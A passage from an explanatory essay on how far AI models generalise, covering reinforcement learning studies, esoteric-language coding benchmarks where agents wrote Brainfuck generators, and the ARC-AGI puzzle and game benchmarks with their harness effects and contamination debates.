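| It needs a new strategy | Count five-letter words made from a few given letters | Count n-letter words when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters | Accuracy stays low, often at 0% |

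In the last example, the model practises listing cases, which becomes impractical when n is large. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need n copies of one letter.

Gains on harder problems varied widely. Accuracy rose by 53 points on logic puzzles but by only 8 in geometry. Reinforcement learning also sometimes made the model less flexible. On one set of matrix problems that required a new strategy, the base model scored 70%, and training on the familiar method lowered its score by 30 points.

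These results show that practising old strategies does not by itself produce new ones. They are weaker evidence on whether reinforcement learning can find a new strategy when the old one stops earning rewards, because the training problems always rewarded the familiar method. The model was also small, and the training was short.

Reinforcement learning sometimes produces better results on combined skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity and moving walls. On several combinations the model had never practised, its score rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. They suggest that programs are easier to combine because their parts can be merged, whereas combining two mathematical methods may require a new idea. Here too, scores stayed near zero on problems that required a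 qualitatively different solution.

### Larger models and agents

Companies now spend far more on reinforcement learning than these experiments cost. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a single run costing $2.6 million, during which the larger of two models improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. This is a large practical gain, but the score is an average over attempts, so it would rise whether the model gained new abilities or became more reliable at ones it already had.

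Some of the better evidence that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities comes from agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the reverse of Yue and colleagues' pattern on its hardest category of tasks. The trained agent did worse than the base agent on a single attempt, but overtook it at about four attempts and reached 81% at 64, where the gap was still widening. On mathematics problems, which did not depend on tools, the models stayed within 5 points of each other. *KARL* (2026), which trained a larger model to search for information, also found gains beyond what sharpening would produce. Learning to search well may let an agent find answers that it would not reach by repeated guessing.

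Results for ordinary reasoning are more mixed. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1, while pass@k depended more on the amount of pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but only pass@1 when applied after fine-tuning on worked solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning with a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the models' limits raised pass@256 in three model families. Some of that gain presumably came from the teacher, as in distillation.

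The source of the reward also matters, because an external check gives the model information it did not already have. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied methods that reward a model for being confident or for agreeing with itself, without checking its answers. They proved that such methods converge towards sharpening, and in their experiments accuracy first rose and then fell.

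Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on the leading commercial models because the companies don't release the versions from before reinforcement learning. Outsiders have to judge those models by their results, including new mathematical proofs.

### Two programming students

Even if reinforcement learning extends what models can do, it may be a very inefficient way to learn. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He said models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and used this to explain why they did so well on tests yet made basic mistakes in ordinary use.

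Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because their success seems to come from a more general ability. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, since companies collect every competition problem they can find and generate more. He suspects that companies also choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on, which would make test scores a poor guide to other work.

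Patel replies by asking what the second student was doing before those 100 hours. People start with years of childhood experience and the results of billions of years of evolution, and pretraining may be a model's equivalent. If so, the comparison includes all of the model's practice but only the last 100 hours of the student's.

Sutskever answers that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data, yet understands what they know more deeply than the model does. He accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so well. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically, so he concludes that people have a better way of learning. This is a good argument against specialised inherited knowledge, but it doesn't fully answer Patel, because a general ability to learn could also have evolved. In that case, pretraining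 would so far be a poor substitute for evolution, but it might improve.

The Manufactoria experiment supports Sutskever on efficiency. At the standard settings of 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each, the model made about 346,000 attempts at one type of puzzle in the 450 steps before the breakthrough. Nobody has published a matched human trial, but people who played the original game surely needed far fewer. The model then solved nearly all the new puzzles of that type, so it did learn a general method, though slowly. Slow learning matters more where attempts are expensive or where no program can score them.

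## Programming languages that models have rarely seen

Someone who can sort a list in Python can usually do so in an unfamiliar language after reading the manual, because the algorithm stays the same and only the syntax changes. Rare programming languages therefore allow a larger version of the base-nine test. A computer can check the answers, and the amount of public code in each language gives a rough idea of how much of it a model saw in training.

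### Eighty problems in five odd languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two integers to converting Roman numerals. The models must solve them in five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or intellectual challenges rather than for practical work. All five can express any computation that Python can. A program counts as correct only if it produces exactly the right output on all six tests.

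Judging by the topic labels that owners add, Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub as these languages. AI companies also have little commercial reason to collect more code in them. But Brainfuck, the best known of the five, dates from 1993, and even Whitespace has 125 labelled repositories, so the languages are rare in the training data rather than absent from it. This makes the shift one of density, not support. We can be certain that a language is new to a model only if the training data cannot contain it, as with Python for a model trained on text from before 1931.

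In Python, this program prints the letter A:

```
print("A")
```

In Brainfuck, this one does the same:

```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells that all start at zero, and a pointer marks the current cell. The first eight plus signs raise cell 0 to 8. The part in square brackets then repeats until cell 0 reaches zero. Each time, `>` moves the pointer to cell 1, eight plus signs add 8 there, `<` moves the pointer back to cell 0, and `-` subtracts 1. After eight rounds, cell 1 contains 64. The last `>` moves to cell 1, `+` makes it 65, and the full stop prints the character with code 65, which is A. The only other command is a comma, which reads one character of input.

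Adding two integers is much harder. The input "5 7" arrives as three characters with the codes 53, 32 and 55, so the program must first turn them into numbers. A cell can't hold more than 255, but one test is 999 + 1, so a correct program has to store each digit in its own cell and carry from one to the next. It also has to handle minus signs.

### What models could do from a prompt

Each model received the problem and documentation for the language. In some runs it also received three solved examples, or could revise its program up to five times after seeing its test results. Every model solved either 79 or all 80 of the problems in Python. The table shows the best result in each esoteric language across all models and prompting methods.

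| Language | What a program consists of | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions | 9 |
| Brainfuck | A string of eight different symbols | 5 |
| Shakespeare | A play whose characters set each other's values by speaking | 2 |
| Unlambda | Nested functions, with no variables | 1 |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 0 |

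The highest score was about 11%, and every solved problem came from the easiest quarter. Sharma and Chopra concluded in March 2026 that the results suggested "fundamental limitations rather than incremental capability gaps". The *EsoLang-Bench* project page made the stronger claim that current code generation comes from memorising training data rather than from genuine programming reasoning.

It is unclear which model achieved the top scores, because the March version of the paper lists them under GPT-5.2 and the revised version lists identical scores under GPT-5.4.

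Sharma and Chopra report that solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In their table, however, the net gain across 25 combinations of model and language is only five solved problems, or 0.25 points. The examples they list are also among the 80 test problems, so a model could have scored 3.75% in each language by copying them, but every model scored zero in Whitespace.

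The Whitespace test may have measured something other than programming. Sharma and Chopra found that models kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, even when told not to, and that the interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected the result. Elsewhere, they describe Whitespace as ignoring visible characters. The spaces in an English sentence would still corrupt a program, but a model could fail this way even if it had worked out the right instructions.

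Examples were more useful in less extreme languages. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on languages including Pyth and Minipy, which are closer to Python. The researchers let a model attempt some problems, checked its solutions by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts. Accuracy rose from 16.67% to 30.82% on one set of Pyth problems, and from 51% to 65% on a different set in Minipy. The models and problems differed from those in EsoLang-Bench, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they show that examples can help with some rare languages.

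### Agents with tools

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on the same problems. Each agent worked through all 80 in order, in a workspace where it could save files, run other programs and test its code without limit. It had a short reference guide to the language and three submissions per problem. After each submission it received the number of tests passed, out of six, but not the tests themselves. Sharma and colleagues left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

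| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
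| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 failed only one of 320 problems. No agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems across three separate sessions. The lowest score, reported for Kimi K2.5, may belong to Kimi K2 Thinking, because the paper's appendix gives that model's identifier in the Kimi K2.5 row.

Contamination from the benchmark itself is unlikely to explain the high scores. The tests were hidden from the agents but are available online. However, Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in early March, the month the benchmark appeared.

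The same six agents scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that familiar benchmarks fail to show large differences in ability. But OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Verified, which makes it a poor comparison. On two other familiar benchmarks, the gaps between the highest and lowest scores were 33 and 44 points, still much less than the 88 points here. Part of the wider gap may come from the format, because an agent that writes good reusable code early can apply it to dozens of later problems, so a modest difference in ability can produce a large difference in score.

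### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents mostly used metaprogramming: they wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck rather than writing it themselves. Such a generator tracks what each cell stores and where the pointer is. If the pointer is at cell 2 and the carry is in cell 5, the agent can add 3 to the carry by writing something like `add("carry", 3)` in Python, and the generator outputs `>>>+++`. The agent no longer has to count arrows, and it can combine small tools it has already tested into larger ones, such as one that adds two numbers digit by digit.

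Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, the longest of them 115 characters. The fourth problem was adding two integers, and its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck, though nothing in the instructions suggested this. The generated code was 24,500 characters long and passed every test. Opus 4.6 used the same generator for later problems and corrected mistakes in the Python rather than in the Brainfuck.

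Sharma and colleagues barred agents from writing Python programs to generate their code, to test how much this technique mattered. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Scores also fell sharply on Befunge-98. Python itself was not essential. When the agents had to write their Brainfuck generators in JavaScript, Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, Opus 4.6 solved 55 and GPT-5.4 solved 79.

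The ban may exaggerate the effect of generators. To enforce it, Sharma and colleagues removed the agents' access to the command line, which also stopped them from running scripts for other purposes, such as checking their work. But Sharma and colleagues understate how much the agents relied on generators in Whitespace. Their online summary states that agents solved Whitespace without building one, yet in the paper's appendix they describe Opus 4.6 writing an 84-line Python tool for producing Whitespace code before it attempted the first problem. A Python program can output invisible characters reliably even if the model that wrote it can't. Such a tool would explain how even Haiku 4.5, which did badly in the other languages, could solve 65 Whitespace problems when no prompted model had solved any.

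### Handing the method to weaker agents

Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass the method on to three weaker agents. They gave the agents written advice, drawn from Opus 4.6's session, to write a generator, store numbers as separate digits and test thoroughly. In another condition, the agents also received working code, taken mainly from Opus 4.6, but no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems the agents solved.

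| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | With advice | With advice and code | Befunge-98: no help | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone hardly helped. With the code, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6's own score on Brainfuck and beat it on Befunge-98. Sharma and colleagues infer that these two agents mainly lacked the ability to build the tools the strategy required, rather than the strategy itself. This is convincing for Brainfuck, although the code gave the agents finished routines for decimal arithmetic and for printing numbers, which are the hardest part of many of the problems.

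The improvement on Befunge-98 is more puzzling, because the code there was only a simulator for running programs and the agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter. The simulator may have been easier to adapt for debugging, but the experiment doesn't show why it helped GPT-5.4 mini so much.

Extra test runs did not make up for the lack of a workable method. When Sharma and colleagues varied the number of test runs allowed per problem, from three to unlimited, Opus 4.6 improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit rose, while Haiku 4.5 solved almost nothing at any setting. Opus 4.6 also used fewer tokens than Sonnet 4.6 to solve the first 20 problems in each language, because each later problem took fewer tokens once Opus had its tools.

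### Why the first agents did so badly

Sharma and Chopra had already tested two agents in March. OpenAI's Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, solved 12.5%. Both solved 8.8% of the Befunge-98 problems. These scores seemed to show that tools could not make up for missing training data.

The most likely cause is that the agents did not build generators, or did not build good ones. Codex could solve Brainfuck problems that process text one character at a time, but it consistently failed when it had to read or print decimal numbers, the same obstacle that led Opus 4.6 to write its generator. A lack of tools is a less likely cause, at least for Claude Code, which in March already had a command line and kept its context between problems.

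Generators can't be the whole explanation. Even with generators forbidden, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved 27 and 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with 10 and 11 for the March agents. The newer agents used better models and worked under more generous rules, with unlimited test runs and instructions to use all three submissions. When Sharma and colleagues allowed only three test runs and one submission, every agent's score fell. But the generous rules helped Haiku 4.5 very little. Nobody has published results for the March models under the June rules, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the rules.

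A harness can greatly change a model's score, as it also does on puzzles designed to be new. A low score from a prompt alone shows what a model can write directly, so it was a mistake to treat the March results as a limit on what a model could work out.

### Adaptation, translation or awkwardness

The low prompted scores may reflect how awkward the languages are. The Python results show that models knew the algorithms, but they do not control for how laborious those algorithms are to write in Brainfuck. A model that got each character right 99.99% of the time would write 24,500 characters without a mistake only 9% of the time. The errors also fit this explanation, since 84% of those in Brainfuck were valid programs that gave the wrong output, according to the *EsoLang-Bench* project page. This suggests that the models had generally learned the symbols but lost track of what their programs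 were doing.

Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, since AI systems have won medals at mathematical olympiads and solved open research problems. That comparison isn't very persuasive, because a tedious task that requires no insight, such as copying out a telephone directory backwards, can still be hard to do without a mistake.

The ban on generators is better evidence. GPT-5.4 had the same training whether it solved 29 Brainfuck problems or 79, so the amount of Brainfuck in its training data cannot account for the difference. Scarce data may still explain some of the remaining failures. To separate the effect of scarce data from that of an inconvenient language, researchers would need to invent equally convenient languages and vary how often each appears in the training data. Sharma and Chopra suggest a similar experiment.

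A second reading is that the agents succeeded only by translating the problems into familiar ones. This is largely true of Brainfuck, and reasoning models did something similar with sums in base seven. The generators use standard ideas, and programmers have published tools that turn ordinary code into Brainfuck, so the strategy may have been in the training data. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also produced generators with much the same structure, although the task may allow few alternatives. Of the four routes to a correct answer, this is recombination rather than a new abstraction.

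But translation still requires learning the target language. A generator is useful only if its basic operations are right, and in Brainfuck even copying a number takes some care, because the usual way of reading a cell destroys its contents. The agents also changed their algorithms to suit the tools they had. The textbook way to check whether two words are rotations of each other (like "listen" and "tenlis") is to write the first word twice and search for the second inside it. In one session, Opus 4.6 rejected this method because searching text is hard in Brainfuck, and chose to try each rotation in turn.

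The best evidence of more direct adaptation comes from Shakespeare, a language in which a character who says "You are a big big cat" sets the listener's value to 4, because a cat is worth 1 and each adjective doubles it. No prompted model solved more than two problems, but as agents, GPT-5.4 solved all 80 and Opus 4.6 solved 70. Sharma and colleagues report that strong agents could write these programs directly. The agents may have seen some Shakespeare code in training, but they could not have relied on memorised solutions to most of the problems. They had to follow unusual rules from a short guide and fix programs that failed, which is a demanding kind of in-context learning.

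### Judging a person by the same standard

If the question is whether an agent can produce a working program in an unfamiliar language, a generated program should count. A human programmer asked to add large numbers in Brainfuck would be sensible to write a program in another language that generates the Brainfuck code. Almost all software is made in a similar way. Programmers write in a convenient language and a compiler turns it into machine code, and nobody concludes from this that they can't program a computer.

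The scores of 27 and 29 without a generator would be more relevant if the question were whether the agent is fluent in Brainfuck, but people would need to face the same restriction. Sharma and Chopra report no human scores. One of them correctly solved most of the problems in all five languages, using only the documentation and an interpreter. This shows that a person can do it, but not how long it takes or how a typical programmer would compare. Without pen, paper or any way to run code, many good programmers would probably fail at the fourth problem.

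A fairer criticism of the agents is that they don't retain what they learn between sessions. A person who had solved 80 problems in Brainfuck would be better at it the following week. An agent keeps its tools only while the files remain in its workspace, and Opus 4.6 had to start again in each new session. Sharma and colleagues suggest letting agents carry notes and code between sessions, which would make their situation more like a person's.

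The method also worked because the agents had nearly ideal conditions. An agent has to know a language's rules before it can translate a task into familiar terms, and these agents did not have to discover the rules, which fit on a page or two for each language. An interpreter also showed them immediately what a program did. Sharma and colleagues see a similar situation in practice with the private programming languages and configuration formats that companies use, many of which come with documentation and software that can check an agent's output.

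## ARC-AGI: puzzles designed to be new

Base-nine sums and Brainfuck programs test generalisation with unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks. Another approach is to invent tasks that have no familiar version. François Chollet, who describes neural networks as interpolating along the data manifold, published a set of such tasks in 2019. That set grew into the ARC-AGI series, which now has three versions. AI systems scored near zero on each version at first and later scored above 90%, but people disagree about how much of that rise reflects an ability to handle new problems.

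### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy more skill with more training data. Suppose a person reaches master level at chess after 2,000 games and a program needs ten million. They now play equally well, but the person learned far more from each game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Without some weighting terms, his formula is

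intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)].

Only tasks that the system learns to do count towards the average. Generalisation difficulty is high when practice leaves much of the correct behaviour undetermined. Sutskever's comparison of two programming students rests on the same idea. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so the formula is mainly a guide to designing tests. A good test should require little prior knowledge, and a system should have to work out the answers rather than rely on practice.

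Chollet tried to meet both conditions with puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, then one more input. The solver must find the rule that connects the pairs and apply it to the last input. In one public puzzle, the inputs are three squares wide and the outputs are nine. Its rule would turn the grid on the left into the one on the right:

```
# # .          # # . # # . . . .
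. . .          . . . . . . . . .
. . #          . . # . . # . . .
               . . . . . . . . .
               . . . . . . . . .
               . . . . . . . . .
               . . . . . . # # .
               . . . . . . . . .
               . . . . . . . . #
```

Each filled square becomes a copy of the whole input, and each empty square becomes an empty block. Other puzzles have other rules, but solving them takes only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as an understanding of objects, counting and symmetry. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, keeps the test puzzles hidden and runs a yearly contest. It also tests the puzzles on people, and according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people with no prior training can solve every puzzle in the second version.

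### Scores on the three versions

Scores on the first version hardly rose as language models grew. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024), but noted that o3 had trained on the public training puzzles.

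The table shows how scores rose on all three versions. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% and 87.5% |
| | Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% |
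| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24.0% |
| | December 2025 | Best commercial model | 37.6% |
| | Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% |
| | December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% and 99.9% |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% and 100% |

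The paired scores for the Astra models come from two different harnesses. In the contests, ARC Prize (2024) records a rise from 33% to 55.5% on the first version during 2024. The latest results, from 4 December 2026, show a much larger rise on the second version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, the level required for the grand prize, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

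### What raised the scores on grid puzzles

Reasoning at length made o3 better than GPT-4o at these puzzles. A reasoning model can write out a possible rule, test it on the examples and try another if it doesn't fit. GPT-4o, which answered without long reasoning, had to find the rule almost at once. But extra reasoning soon helped less, and using 172 times as much computation raised o3's score by only 12 points.

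Program search uses the same cycle of guessing and checking, but with code. The system generates many short programs, runs each on the example inputs and keeps those that produce the right outputs. For the puzzle above, a correct program would go through the nine input squares and paste a copy of the grid for each filled one. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports solving 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles this way without a neural network, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

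A language model can make the search much faster by suggesting plausible programs and revising the ones that fail. ARC Prize (2025) calls this a refinement loop. In December 2025, the best system using such a loop scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, 16 points more than the best commercial model on its own. Later that month, the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles by putting its own prompts and code around GPT-5.2 (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). The method depends on being able to check each program immediately and exactly against the puzzle's examples, and many practical tasks offer no such check.

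Another method, test-time training, changes the model's weights during the test. Three examples are far too few for ordinary training, but a program can turn them into many practice puzzles. Using each example in turn as the question, with the other two as its examples, gives three. Rotating and reflecting the grids turns these into 24, and swapping colours produces many more. The model trains briefly on these puzzles, answers the real question and then returns to its original weights for the next puzzle.

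CompressARC is an extreme version of this method. It has no pretraining and learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone, yet ARC Prize credits it with 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1. It cannot be recalling similar puzzles, because it has never seen any. However, its network has useful assumptions about grids built in, and it solved only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

Developers can also write programs that generate thousands of practice puzzles. The winning entry in the 2025 contest combined such puzzles with test-time training. Even tiny networks can do fairly well on these puzzles. One with about 7 million weights scored around 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and in 2026 one with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. These networks can do little besides grid puzzles, so a good score does not by itself demonstrate general intelligence.

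### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with turn-based games. At each step, an agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells it which squares form objects, what the actions do or how to win.

In ls20, one of the 25 public games, the screen shows a kind of maze. A player who tries the actions can discover that these move a small block. A symbol in the corner changes whenever the block crosses a certain tile, and the player completes the level by moving the block into a door marked with the matching symbol. The player has to infer all of this from changes in the grid. Later levels add complications, so a player who has only memorised the moves for the first level will get stuck.

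The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize compares the agent's number of actions with a baseline from people playing for the first time. An agent scores 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline, so a score of 7.8% does not mean it completed 7.8% of the levels. One reason to penalise extra actions is that random search beat some of the games in an early preview, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*.

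The human baseline is set above a typical person's performance. Chollet explained in a forum discussion that the foundation had tested about 500 people and given each game to ten of them. Between two and eight people completed all the levels of each game, and the baseline is the second-lowest number of actions. ARC Prize can therefore say that people solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48%.

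Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and it scored 7.8%, the best result up to then. OpenAI found the low score puzzling, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed.

### Remembering between moves

OpenAI traced much of the problem to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest entries.

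OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised older material instead of deleting it. With both changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text. Both settings were already standard in OpenAI's own products.

ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With a "provider adapter", the developer's software preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. The table gives results on hidden games, taken from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal.

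| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | not reported |

With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The 99.9% result also cost less than the 62.7% result, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model needed fewer steps with better memory.

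Thinking longer before each move mattered much less. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit presumably came from a better record of the game so far.

### Credit for the harness and the model

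Constantin's title overstates the harness's role. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol much the same help in July, and it scored 38.3% on the public games. Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games that were, if anything, harder, so most of that difference must come from the model. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard harness also shows this. The harness does explain the gap between Astra's own two scores, but that gap reflects the damage done by forgetting as much as any help with the puzzles, since a person who lost their train of thought after every move would do badly too.

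The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet said in July that developers may use general settings available to all customers, but not harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted that comparisons would be less equal if companies used different settings, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and costs.

Some harnesses give the model a strategy as well as a memory. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. Schema reached about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat inflated because when a game scored below 80, they replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher result. Still, the method clearly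 helped, much as working code from Opus 4.6 helped weaker agents with Brainfuck.

In July, people had to build the strategy of writing down a game's rules into the Schema harness. By September, Astra could use a version of this strategy unprompted and without Schema. ARC Prize found that Astra described the games as logical rules and invented a compact shorthand to keep track of them. In one game, its notes recorded the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms.

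### Practice on similar puzzles

Hiding the test puzzles prevents models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train models on puzzles of the same kind. A hidden puzzle's grid and rule may then be new to a model even though the type of problem is familiar, as when it adds two twelve-digit numbers it has not seen together before.

There is good evidence that this happened with the grid puzzles. o3 was trained on the public set, and *ARC Prize 2025* describes "new forms of benchmark contamination". Researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids made of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours, and its reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number. It must have learned this colour code from ARC material in its training data. The model was plainly familiar with the format, though this does not show that it had seen the test puzzles.

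The scores also dropped each time ARC Prize introduced a new version. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on the first version and 68.8% on the second, but no leading model reached 1% on the third. A fully general ability should have carried over better. But the newer versions are also harder, and the original harness for the third discarded information that models needed, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of familiarity alone.

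The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is weaker. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, but nobody has shown that the two sets are equally difficult. OpenAI's summary of Astra's training data is too general to show whether Astra was trained on similar games. Chollet expected companies to try training models on such games. In a February 2026 post, he predicted that models would master the benchmark in about a year, or sooner if companies targeted it as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2.

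Even if Astra had practised on thousands of invented games, the result would still have some value, because Astra had to discover the rules of each new game and did so in fewer moves than most people. But practice would weaken the link with Chollet's definition, in which experience is part of the denominator. ARC Prize counts the agent's actions during the game and the cost of the run, not the training beforehand. A system that had practised on a million similar games could therefore get the same score as one that had practised on none, although Chollet's formula would rate the second as far more intelligent.

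### From puzzles to other problems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he argues that nobody yet knows how robust its models of the games are. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. In the games, the whole situation fits on one screen, every action has a visible result, and finishing a level confirms that the player has found the goal. Open-ended real-world tasks often lack these features.

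The agents also receive each screen as text, so they do not have to interpret an image. This may explain how GPT-6.2 Astra could score 100% here and still make mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam*, where most of the errors across models were visual. The difference is also consistent with Boglioni and colleagues' finding that success on one unfamiliar test is a poor guide to success on another.

NVIDIA (2026) took AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up code for graphics processors, and connected it to ARC-AGI-3 with new tools. Running Claude Opus 5, AVO scored 100% on the public games. NVIDIA compares this with a score of 30% for the model alone, although that figure appears to come from the hidden games. The result is some evidence that the design is useful more widely, since the same general approach to memory, testing and supervision worked in two very different settings, both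 of which provide clear feedback. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers also attribute recent mathematical proofs to the same combination of setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* recounts Chollet's argument that simply making models larger had reached its limits and that AI needed systems able to adapt to new problems. The early ARC-AGI scores support him, because years of growth raised language models' scores only from 0% to 5%. The later scores are partly evidence against a broader scepticism about language models, because o3 and Astra came from the same line of development, with much more training in reasoning.

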